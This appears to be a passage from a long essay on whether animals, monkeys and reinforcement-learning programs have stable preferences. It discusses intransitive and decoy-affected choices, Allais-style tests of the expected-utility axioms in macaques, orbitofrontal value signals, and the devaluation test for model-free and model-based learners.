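The worm *C. elegans* has cyclic preferences among some smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The cycle did not come from pooling worms with different rankings, whereas the cycle in Guala's hiring committee comes from combining its members' different rankings. The researchers adjusted the doses to find a combination that reliably produced a cycle, so the result is evidence that such cycles occur, but not that they are common. They attribute the cycle to how smells interact inside a single sensory neuron. If one smell changes the neuron's response to a second smell more than the second changes its response to the first, the worm's reaction to a smell depends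 on which other smell is present.

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of sugar water they supplied. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, and C to D, but D to A. The other twelve bees' choices fitted a fixed ranking, but also a process that compares flowers one feature at a time.

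In a field experiment published in 2001, twelve wild gray jays in Ontario collected raisins from wire-mesh tubes to store for the winter. Going further into a tube presumably seemed more dangerous to them. Each jay chose between each pair of options on 50 visits.

| Options | Average share of visits to the nearer food | Range across the 12 jays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 2 at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
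| 2 raisins at 42 cm, or 3 at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 3 at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three at these distances. If their preferences were transitive, they would also have preferred one to three, but none clearly did. Three jays leaned towards the three raisins, but this preference was not clear after allowing for the number of tests. The jays' choices therefore violated transitivity but did not firmly establish a cycle.

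The rule "take the nearer food unless the other has at least two more raisins" would produce a full cycle. A jay that followed it loosely would choose much as these jays did. The rule depends only on differences between the two options, so it involves no separate value for each option.

Such failures seem to be in the minority. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of human and animal data in which violations of transitivity were relatively scarce. This is good evidence of consistency only when there are many options, because random choices among three options avoid a cycle three times out of four. Random choices among ten options would produce cycles in about 30 of the 120 possible groups of three. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* compares choices with chance in this way. According to Katzen and colleagues, the male flies' choices ranked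 females from ten inbred strains in a single hierarchy.

### Adding a worse option

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether an organism needs a brain to show another kind of inconsistency. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds first chose between a food they liked and one they liked less. When offered a third food that they liked even less, the slime moulds chose the first food much more often.

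This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option never raises the share of choices that go to an existing one. The violation rules out a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score and choices vary only through random noise. The slime moulds could still have a stable ranking, since their favourite stayed the same.

The mechanism need not involve anything like deliberation. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* identifies positive feedback as the key process in collective decisions, including those made by the many parts of a slime mould. This means that a small early lead for one option attracts more support and grows. Colonies of *Temnothorax* ants also decide collectively, but in some situations a worse option does not affect their choice of nest. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, counts any selection between options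 as a decision if it depends on features the organism can perceive. According to the review, simply moving towards or away from a stimulus could produce most of the slime mould's choices between options that differ in one feature.

Experiments on animals with brains have given mixed results. Bateson (2002) found that starlings' choices satisfied both transitivity and regularity, although adding a third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over the runner-up. Discover Magazine's *Bees have irrational biases when choosing which flowers to feed on* describes a more recent experiment in which adding a worse flower made an intermediate one relatively more attractive to bumblebees. Sensitivity to the available options therefore doesn't distinguish organisms with brains from those without.

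### How hunger can reverse a choice

Some choices look inconsistent until we consider the chooser's condition. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These choices form a cycle only because the diner's appetite has changed.

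An invented example shows how an animal can reverse a choice while always maximizing its chance of survival. A jay can safely take one raisin nearby, or take three raisins further away with a 10% chance that a predator kills it. If it lives, its chance of surviving the winter is 55% if it has stored three items of food, 75% with five, 92% with nine and 94% with eleven.

| Items already in store | Survival after the near raisin | Survival after trying for three | Better choice |
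|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.9 × 75% ≈ 68% | Three raisins |
| 8 | 92% | 0.9 × 94% ≈ 85% | Near raisin |

One utility function fits both choices, though an observer who recorded only raisins and distances would conclude that the jay had contradicted itself. The function gives death a utility of 0 and each level of stored food a utility equal to the chance of surviving the winter with it. It also predicts that the jay with two items will try for the three raisins as long as the risk is below about 27%, while the jay with eight will refuse if the risk is above about 2%.

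Researchers could blame any inconsistent choice on a change in hunger, so they need to measure or control it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues controlled hunger in starlings that chose between a larger meal after a long wait and a smaller meal after a short one. Both options gave the same amount of food per second of waiting, but the larger meal supplied more food overall because a fixed pause separated the trials. During training, the starlings also met one of two poorer options, called decoys. One decoy supplied more food than the other, so the birds' total intake depended on which one they had.

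When the researchers let intake vary, birds that had eaten less tended to favour the larger meal more, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers evened out intake with extra food, they detected no decoy effect. When they varied intake without a decoy, the birds' preferences changed in the same direction as before. This is good evidence that hunger alone can mimic a decoy effect. However, with only six birds in each decoy group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of comparison itself.

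Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain some earlier results. In a gray jay experiment other than the one with three distances, one group had collected about 62 raisins before the critical choice and the other about 25. The group with fewer raisins was more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward, as in the example above. But Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency. In the experiment with three distances, the researcher used each possible order of the three tests equally often, so steady growth in the jays' stores would not obviously explain the average results.

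An organism's choices can depend on its past condition as well as its present one. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reports experiments in which animals met one food when they needed it more, for example because they were hungrier, and another food when they needed it less. Starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers later tended to favour the food they had met when they needed it more.

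### When an unchosen food is insurance

An animal can choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A, even when it is equally hungry each time. Houston, McNamara and Steer showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) that this can happen when the options available now affect what the animal can expect later. For example, a food it doesn't choose now may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

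Suppose an animal needs three units of food to survive the night and has two turns to find them. The same two foods are available on both turns.

- Food A gives one unit 90% of the time and two units 10% of the time.
- Food B gives two units 70% of the time and nothing otherwise.
- Food C gives three units 30% of the time and nothing otherwise.

The table gives the animal's chance of survival for each first choice, if it makes the best choice on the second turn.

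| Foods available | Survival after each first choice | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 73%, B 70% | A |
| B and C | B 58%, C 51% | B |
| A and C | A 37%, C 51% | C |

The animal takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Taking A first usually leaves it needing two more units. B supplies those two units 70% of the time and C only 30%, so A is a much better first choice when the alternative is B than when it is C. No utility function over the three foods fits this cycle, but a utility function that assigns a higher value to survival than to death fits every choice.

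This explanation can be tested, unlike a description that just adds the menu to each outcome. If all three foods were always available on the second turn, the chance of survival would be 73% after choosing A first, 79% after B and 51% after C. The animal should then prefer B to A and A to C, whichever pair it faced on the first turn. A jay that compared only the differences between options would have no reason to change its choices in this way.

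*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) extends the argument to an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain. Ignoring the food at hand can be worthwhile because that food might soon disappear or a better one might return. As BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains, the best policy can then be to choose food A over B, B over C, and C over A.

These models cast doubt on inferring a lack of agency from inconsistent choices, though they do not establish that real bees or jays had such reasons for their choices. The animal in the example looks ahead and adjusts to what happens, but its choices form a cycle. A worm that steers towards denser food passes GARP without needing to do either.

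### Fitness as a utility function

Biologists often treat an organism's behaviour as maximizing its fitness, which is roughly its expected contribution to later generations. They use survival and the rate of food gain as substitutes that are easier to measure. An observer can use fitness to predict certain choices in advance and to explain why it can make sense for hunger to reverse a preference.

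But an organism can have consistent preferences without maximizing fitness. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer one. Katzen and colleagues calculate that worms maximizing growth should have fed only from the denser stream whenever the densities differed. Instead, the worms divided their pumps between the streams. A varied diet might have benefits, or a worm might keep sampling both sides in case something better appears, but Katzen and colleagues had no evidence for either explanation. A worm may also be unable to stop its head from swinging into the other stream.

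An organism would not need to represent fitness in order to maximize it. Natural selection could favour a steering rule because it usually leads to food, without giving the worm any internal measure of its expected descendants. Fitness would then be a utility function in the descriptive sense, and it would help explain the behaviour through the history of the species.

### Applying the five views to the worm

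On the behavioural interpretation, the result supports attributing to the average worm a utility function over the two foods. Whether a single worm has one depends on how it would choose across many budgets, which nobody tested. The same interpretation implies that worms have no utility function over the three smells at the doses that produced a cycle. Both can be true because a chooser can be consistent about some outcomes and inconsistent about others.

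A mentalist would be more interested in the effect of experience. After a day with both foods, the worms' choices shifted towards the better one across the range of prices, much as changing one stored number in a program can change many choices. This gives the mentalist some support, but a change in how strongly the worm responds to a smell could have the same effect without any comparison of outcomes. AWC's activity also didn't track utility, so the mentalist has no identified state that plays the part of a utility function.

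The food result is informative despite Shah's construction, because Katzen and colleagues defined the outcomes as amounts of each food and the worms could have violated GARP. An observer could use Shah's construction to remove the cycle among smells by counting "diacetyl when trimethylthiazole is the alternative" as a separate outcome. The interaction inside the sensory neurons explains the cycle better, since it identifies a cause that researchers can investigate.

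The steering rule would make worms choose food consistently whether or not natural selection favoured consistency as such. Defenders of coherence arguments could say that selection has favoured efficient feeding, which is why Katzen and colleagues expected worms to choose food consistently. But the cycle among smells has also survived selection, perhaps because it does worms little harm in nature.

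On the predictive view, whether the worm wants a good mixture of food depends on whether saying so predicts its behaviour better than saying that it spends longer on the denser side, with a bias towards one food. In these experiments, the two descriptions predict almost the same behaviour and are about equally short. The worm is therefore a similar case to Dennett's thermostat.

A devaluation experiment could separate these interpretations further. Researchers could add a different salt to each stream, so that each salt signaled one of the foods. They could then pair the better food with illness in a dish without salts, and offer the worms a choice between the two salts with no food present. A worm that had only learned to approach a salt should still approach the one that had accompanied the better food. If a worm avoided that salt at once, it would be responding to the current value of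 the absent food.

That second result would favour the mentalist's explanation over a fixed steering rule, because attributing a goal to the worm would predict behaviour that the rule did not. Someone who holds the behavioural interpretation would treat either result as further information about the worm's preferences, and would learn more from testing individual worms on many crossing budgets. Researchers could also alter the activity of the remaining food-sensing neurons and see whether choices at every price shifted together. A worm that tracked the value of an absent food would come closer to meeting Bradley's definition of an agent, which requires representing and evaluating an environment, even if its choices among three smells still formed a cycle.

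## Whether monkeys and people follow the axioms when outcomes are uncertain

A chooser can rank foods consistently and still make choices that expected utility can't describe, because expected utility also requires Continuity and Independence, which concern lotteries. Economists have tested Independence on people since the 1950s. More recently, neuroscientists have tested both axioms on rhesus macaques, which will make hundreds of choices a day for juice. They can also record from single neurons while a macaque chooses, to see whether neural activity changes with the value of the options.

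### The Allais choices

Allais asked people about two hypothetical choices. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, but most later versions use $1 million and $5 million.

- First choice: A is $1 million for certain. B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Second choice: C is an 11% chance of $1 million, and D is a 10% chance of $5 million. Both otherwise pay nothing.

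Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Suppose a utility function u, with amounts in millions, fits both preferences. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Someone very wary of risk can maximize expected utility by taking A, but must then take C as well.

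We can see why by imagining that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage himself at first preferred A to B and D to C. After listing the prizes by ticket, he switched from D to C and concluded that he had corrected a mistake.

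### Weighting the probabilities

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky took such preferences as facts to explain. Their prospect theory of 1979 assigns utilities to gains and losses, measured from a reference point, and multiplies them by decision weights instead of probabilities. The original version weighted the probability of each prize separately, which could make a gamble look better than another that was at least as good in every respect. Cumulative prospect theory, published in 1992, avoids this by weighting the chance of getting at least a certain prize. For a gamble with possible prizes of nothing, x and a larger prize y, with u(0) = 0, the value is:

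V = w(chance of at least x) × u(x) + w(chance of y) × [u(y) − u(x)]

If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. A common alternative is w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), where α controls the shape of the curve and β its height. When α is below 1, the curve gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, going from certainty to a 99% chance lowers the weight by 0.049, nearly six times as much as going from 11% to 10%.

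The table applies these weights to the Allais options, with a utility of 1 for $1 million and 1.25 for $5 million.

| Option | Expected utility | Value with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 1.015 | 0.996 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.224 |

B and D have the higher expected utilities, while A and D have the higher weighted values. The utilities are the same in both columns, so a chooser could have a utility for every prize without maximizing expected utility.

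### Whether the Allais preferences are rational

Prospect theory doesn't imply that people should choose in this way, but Buchak argues in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* that they reasonably can. Under orthodox theory, people can decide how much they value each prize, but not how much weight to give a chance of something better against the risk of something worse. She argues that two people who agree about the prizes and the odds could still reasonably differ about that weight.

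For these gambles, her formula has the same form as the one above, but she interprets the weights differently. The chooser judges the probabilities correctly, and the weight measures how much the chooser cares about a given chance of improving on the worst possible result. If the weight is p² and the utilities are as before, A is worth 1 and B about 0.983, while C is worth 0.0121 and D 0.0125. This chooser takes A over B because A guarantees $1 million, and D over C because neither guarantees a prize and D offers a chance at the larger one.

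Defenders of expected utility can reply that the outcomes need a better description. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing after taking a long shot, because it brings regret. If regret lowers the utility of nothing by d in option B, A is better than B when

1 > 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.89 − 0.01d

which holds if d is more than 1.5. The regret would have to be worse than the loss of the million itself. That isn't absurd, and Broome's requirement for separating two outcomes seems to allow it, since regret is a reasonable thing to want to avoid.

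But some people who prefer A and D may not be avoiding regret. If a person would forget the choice before learning the result and still preferred A and D, regret couldn't be the reason. A defender of Independence could then count "nothing, after taking an unnecessary risk" as a separate outcome, but if every gamble has its own prizes, as in Shah's construction, Independence rules out nothing. Redescription therefore works only for people whose regret we could detect in other choices. For anyone else, the orthodox theorist has to argue, as Savage did, that tickets with the same prize under both options shouldn't affect the decision.

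### Four monkeys and Continuity

Economists have generally considered Continuity too plausible to need testing. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues tested it on four male macaques in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021). On each trial, a monkey saw two symbols showing amounts of juice and their probabilities, chose one, and received whatever juice that option yielded. Each animal had more than 10,000 practice trials.

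The researchers first checked whether the monkeys ranked guaranteed amounts of juice consistently. They tested 141 sets of three amounts, and in every set a monkey that usually took A over B and B over C also usually took A over C. In 125 of the sets, the preference for A over C was at least as strong as each of the other two preferences.

The monkeys then chose between the middle amount for certain and a gamble between the largest and smallest. Every monkey preferred the sure juice when the chance of the largest amount was low and the gamble when it was high. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses the same procedure to measure utility. The chance at which the monkeys switched also rose, as it should, when the sure amount went up from 0.25 to 0.35 ml and when the largest amount fell from 0.50 to 0.40 ml.

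These results rule out lexicographic choice, in which a monkey would always take the larger possible prize and consider probability only to break ties. They don't cover the cases that make Continuity look doubtful in people, such as a tiny chance of death, because the worst outcome was little or no juice. The experiment also didn't really test Completeness, because the monkeys had to take one option to get any juice, and the researchers excluded the low-value pairs for which an animal sometimes refused to choose. An even split between two options could indicate either indifference or a preferential gap.

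For two of the monkeys, the researchers fitted a utility function and used it to predict the switching points. These predictions were closer than those based on the average amount of juice, by a factor of about four for one monkey and five for the other. But the switching points drifted over days and months, and in all four animals they fell by 2 to 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The monkeys became more willing to gamble, perhaps because they had drunk more. A single utility function therefore described choices made in one day better than choices made over a year.

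### Three monkeys and Independence

Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, ran the equivalent of the Allais test on three macaques, with prizes of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml. Each monkey faced 18 pairs of choices built like Allais's, in which the second choice moves the same amount of probability from the middle prize to nothing in both options. In another 18 pairs, the second choice multiplies the chances of winning in both options by the same fraction. Each monkey faced every choice many times, so the researchers could measure how often it took the safer option.

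The monkeys' majority preference reversed in only 9 of the 108 tests. Eight of these reversals came from one monkey, all in the opposite direction from Allais's pattern. The monkey took the gamble over the sure juice in the first choice and the safer option in the second.

Smaller shifts were common. The researchers' measure of a shift equals half the change in how often the monkey took the safer option, and it differed significantly from zero in 50 tests. Not all of these shifts violate Independence. If a monkey is more consistent when the difference in expected utility is larger, dividing both chances by four will make its choices more random without changing which option it prefers.

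The Allais-type tests don't have this problem, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices. Choices shifted significantly in 22 of these 54 tests, and we would expect about three by chance. The largest shifts for the three monkeys were about 51, 33 and 25 percentage points. Some shifts could still reflect noise if gambles with three prizes were harder to judge than gambles with two. But extra noise would only bring choices closer to an even split, so it can't explain the reversals.

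Probability weighting can explain the reversals. The monkeys' best-fitting curves had α above 1, so they bent the opposite way from the curve in the table above. For the monkey with eight reversals, the fitted values were α = 1.86 and β = 0.42, with utility almost proportional to the amount of juice. The table below shows what these values imply for an invented Allais-type test.

| Option | Value for this monkey |
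|---|---|
| 0.25 ml for certain | 0.50 |
| 10% chance of 0.5 ml, 70% chance of 0.25 ml | 0.55 |
| 30% chance of 0.25 ml | 0.27 |
| 10% chance of 0.5 ml | 0.14 |

The monkey should take the gamble in the first choice and the safer option in the second. It gives an 80% chance of some juice a weight of 0.97, so it hardly minds the risk of getting none in the first gamble.

Expected utility was still a good approximation. On a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, replacing the average amount of juice with expected utility improved the fit by 55, 26 and 101 points in the three monkeys. Adding probability weights improved it by a further 9, 4 and 5. Expected utility predicted no shifts in the Allais-type tests, while the weights predicted the direction and size of the shifts, but only modestly, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.46.

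The monkeys reversed their preferences less often than people do, perhaps because they had seen such gambles tens of thousands of times, whereas human subjects usually answer a few questions once each. Even so, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues cite studies in which many people satisfied Independence, and others in which people violated it in the opposite direction from Allais's pattern. When the researchers extrapolated from their monkeys to the gambles in 39 human studies, they correctly predicted the direction of the shift in 82% of the studies. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 67%. This is some evidence that similar processes affect both species, though it relies on predicting how monkeys would have chosen between gambles they never saw.

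When macaques chose between small amounts of juice, Transitivity and Continuity held wherever researchers tested them, while Independence failed often but usually by a small amount. Many people also violate Independence, especially when one option is certain. Monkeys and people still choose systematically, though. Someone who knew a monkey's utilities and probability weights could predict most of its choices, and would do almost as well with the utilities alone.

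### Neurons that follow indifference curves

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, looked for a neural counterpart of utility in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Two macaques chose between bundles of two juices. In one test, a monkey chose 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice as often as a mixture of 0.3 ml blackcurrant and 0.3 ml grape, so it would give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. Bundles that a monkey chose equally often lie on the same indifference curve.

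A neuron that registers value should respond equally to all the bundles on one curve, and its activity should rise or fall steadily from one curve to the next. Of 391 neurons that were active while the monkeys chose between two bundles, 152 (39%) responded this way. Their activity tracked preference even when the preferred bundle contained less of one juice. A computer program could use the activity to distinguish bundles on different curves with over 80% accuracy, but did no better than chance with bundles on the same curve. Many other neurons responded to the amount of only one juice, but their combined activity also followed the curves.

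This is much better evidence for the mentalist than anything from the worm, because these neurons combined two different goods at the rate that particular monkey traded them. Their activity is a good candidate for a state that functions as value.

However, these results are not evidence of a single stable utility function. The experiment involved no gambles, so it tested only the order of the bundles, not the distances between them. The researchers also stopped recording when the monkeys became full enough to change how they traded one juice for the other. A later paper, *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), reports an experiment that continued past that point. As the monkeys drank, some juices lost more value than others, and the neurons' responses changed accordingly. The signal tracks what a juice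 is currently worth to the monkey, so no fixed scale of juices will match it.

Fumagalli doubts that decision theory should rest on a neural utility, partly because "utility" already has several meanings, each with its own problems of definition and measurement. A number that represents preferences, the pleasure an outcome brings and a quantity that neurons compute need not agree. Of the 152 neurons recorded, 107 became more active as value rose and 45 became less active. Some tracked the value of the chosen bundle, some its advantage over the other bundle, and some the value of the rejected bundle. To call one of these signals "the utility", a researcher must choose the neurons, the moment and the scale, and the natural way to check that selection is to compare the signal with the monkey's choices. Fumagalli's objection is strong against replacing the economist's utility with a neural one,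 but it doesn't apply to using neurons to find out how a monkey chooses.

### What would show that the signal causes choice

A neural signal can track value without producing the choice. For example, neurons that register the value of the chosen bundle might reflect a decision already made elsewhere. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* also points out that a neuron that encodes how likely the animal is to choose an option can be mistaken for one that encodes the option's value. An animal could learn these choice tendencies directly from reward, without estimating the options' values.

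Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, use this possibility to question whether brains compute value at all. A player who learns to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each has acquired three tendencies, but these are not estimates of what each move is worth. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that rewards adjust the tendencies during learning by adding up different benefits on one scale, so value shapes them before the player chooses. He may be right about learning, but his reply concedes that the choice itself could occur without any comparison of values. Sripada also distinguishes value as a mechanism from the utility that the axioms define, so in his view an animal can choose by comparing values and still violate Independence.

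Changing the signal is a more direct test. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric current through the region while macaques considered juices (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, 2020). A low current raised the value of individual offers and shifted choices in the predicted direction, while a high current made choices more variable. The high current might have spread to nearby fibres, so Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa used much weaker currents (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, 2022). The monkeys saw two offers in turn. Current during the second offer, when they could first compare the two, made their choices less consistent without changing the average rate at which they traded one juice for the other. Current during the first offer had no such effect. The monkeys responded as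 quickly as before and made no more errors, so they had probably not lost interest.

The weak currents increased variability at 5 to 15 microamps, but the earlier experiment had found extra variability only at 125 microamps, not at 25 or 50. Unless something explains why the effect disappears and returns as the current rises, the evidence that this region compares values is weaker than the evidence that it supplies them.

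Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex and found that choices between juices became erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both this region and a connected one, the dorsomedial striatum. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part in rats and found no effect on their choices. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The method disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task, so it was working. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*,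 concluded that the region's signals help rats learn from results. The studies differed in the exact areas and tasks, and either difference might explain the conflict.

Switching off a brain region can show that choice depends on it, but not that it supplies value, since disrupting memory or attention could also make choices erratic. A better test would be to raise the value signal for one juice by a known amount. If the signal causes choice as the mentalist supposes, the monkey should become more willing to trade every other juice for that one, and the effect should extend to gambles. If stimulation made a guaranteed drink of grape juice worth 0.2 more, expected utility predicts that a 50% chance of the drink would become worth 0.1 more, while prospect theory predicts an increase of 0.2 times the decision weight that the monkey gives to a 50% chance.

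## Whether training on reward gives an agent stable preferences

Neuroscientists have to infer from recordings whether a monkey's brain holds a value for each option, but researchers can directly read and change the values stored in a program that learns from reward. This makes it easier to distinguish the reward function from any utility function that describes the trained program's preferences.

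### How a program learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It then observes the next state, which depends partly on its action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the user defines the reward function to encourage some behaviour. The program looks for a policy that maximizes its expected total reward.

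Most programs discount rewards that arrive later. If the rewards from now on are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the discounted total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth only 7.29 if it arrives three steps later.

Many programs choose by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that will follow if the program takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a common way to learn these values, called Q-learning. After each action, the program revises its estimate:

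new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next state. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse things turned out than the program had estimated. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves in response.

Suppose a robot can take a crumb, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the trial, or open a door, which gives nothing but leads to an apple worth 1. All its estimates start at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The first time it opens the door and takes the apple, its estimate for taking the apple rises to 0.1. The second time, opening the door leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.1, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.009. After many trials the estimates approach 1 for the apple and 0.9 for the door, and the robot opens the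 door even though the crumb would give a reward sooner.

To learn this, the robot has to try the door often enough. A greedy robot, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, would never open the door if it tried the crumb first. Designers therefore usually make such programs act at random some of the time.

### Two levers

A greedy learner chooses between two levers. The left lever pays 0.8 per press and the right lever pays 0.4, and the learner's estimates match these amounts. Each press is a separate trial, so there are no later rewards to discount. The left lever then stops paying. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unpaid press lowers the learner's estimate for the left lever by a tenth.

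| Unpaid presses of the left lever | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the left lever | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The learner presses the left lever seven more times before its estimate falls below 0.40, and then switches to the right lever.

A second program, a planner, stores a model of what each lever delivers and uses it to work out the best choice each time. When someone tells it that the left lever no longer delivers a reward, it changes one entry in the model and switches levers at once.

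The planner preferred more reward to less throughout, and it learned something about a lever. The greedy learner's preferences are harder to describe, because it has only one number for each lever, which doesn't separate what the lever delivers from how much the learner wants it. The number would fall in the same way whether the lever stopped delivering food or the food became worthless. If the outcomes are amounts of reward, the learner chose no reward over a reward of 0.4 seven times in a row. A mentalist would want to say that it still preferred more reward but falsely believed that the left lever delivered it, and nothing in the learner would confirm or rule that out. Karla's preferences about the weather are ambiguous in a similar way, but here the ambiguity remains even though we can inspect the whole of the learner.

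The learner's ranking of the levers also depends on its history. Suppose someone repairs the left lever after the learner has switched. The learner never presses that lever again, so the repair doesn't change its ranking. An identical program that never pressed the left lever while it was broken still presses it. The two programs have the same reward function and face the same levers but make opposite choices.

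### The devaluation test

Animal psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects the action to produce and how much it now wants that result. A situation can trigger a habit without any such expectation. The two can look the same while the action keeps producing the result, so psychologists change the result's value and see whether the behavior changes.

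In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a test of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then injected some of them with lithium chloride to make them ill after eating the pellets. A comparison group had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. Both groups could then press the lever, but it no longer delivered pellets, because a rat that received one and found it disgusting could learn from that experience to stop pressing.

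The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less, so they must have drawn on some knowledge of what pressing had produced. They did not stop completely, and Dickinson later suggested that the remaining presses were habits. In later experiments, rats that had trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation of the reward. Rats previously exposed to amphetamine acted from habit after only limited training. An animal can therefore keep pressing the same lever while the reason it presses changes.

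The two programs would behave differently in the same test. Suppose the left lever delivers sugar pellets worth 0.8 and the right lever delivers grain worth 0.4, and an experimenter makes the pellets worthless while the programs are away from the levers. The greedy learner still has 0.8 stored for the left lever, so it presses that one first. The planner predicts that the left lever will deliver pellets, looks up their new value and presses the right lever. Researchers call programs like the greedy learner model-free and programs like the planner model-based.

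Failing the devaluation test doesn't show that an animal stores action values. In one computational model of habit, an action becomes stronger just because the animal has taken it recently, and the model still reproduces the same failure.

An animal can also gain a preference that no earlier reward has trained. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* describes rats that had learned to associate a lever with a spray of very salty water. Researchers injected them with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. Almost at once, the rats went to the lever and gnawed at it, although no spray came. According to the essay, standard machine learning algorithms probably would not do this, because a reward learner would first have to nibble the lever by chance while short of salt and find it rewarding. That is true of the greedy learner, but a planner could do it if it predicted salt water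 and had a separate rule linking the value of salt to the body's needs. The lever training would not have supplied that rule.

### Habits and minimal agency

Researchers routinely use the word "agent" for any program that learns from reward. Butlin thinks they are right, at least about the most basic form of agency. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must learn to respond to an internal state because that state indicates something about the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. But AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, also meets it, even though it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

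Butlin's solution is to require instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because it contributes to success over a series of steps. AlexNet was given the correct label for each photograph during training, and its answers had no effect on which photograph came next. The robot with the door is given rewards instead of correct answers, and has to learn that opening the door gives access to the apple. It therefore counts as a minimal agent.

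The same robot would fail the devaluation test. If the apple became worthless while the robot was elsewhere, the robot's estimate for opening the door would still be 0.9. So a system can satisfy Butlin's condition while acting purely from habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) reserves a more demanding description, "action for reasons", for systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead, as the planner does and the robot doesn't.

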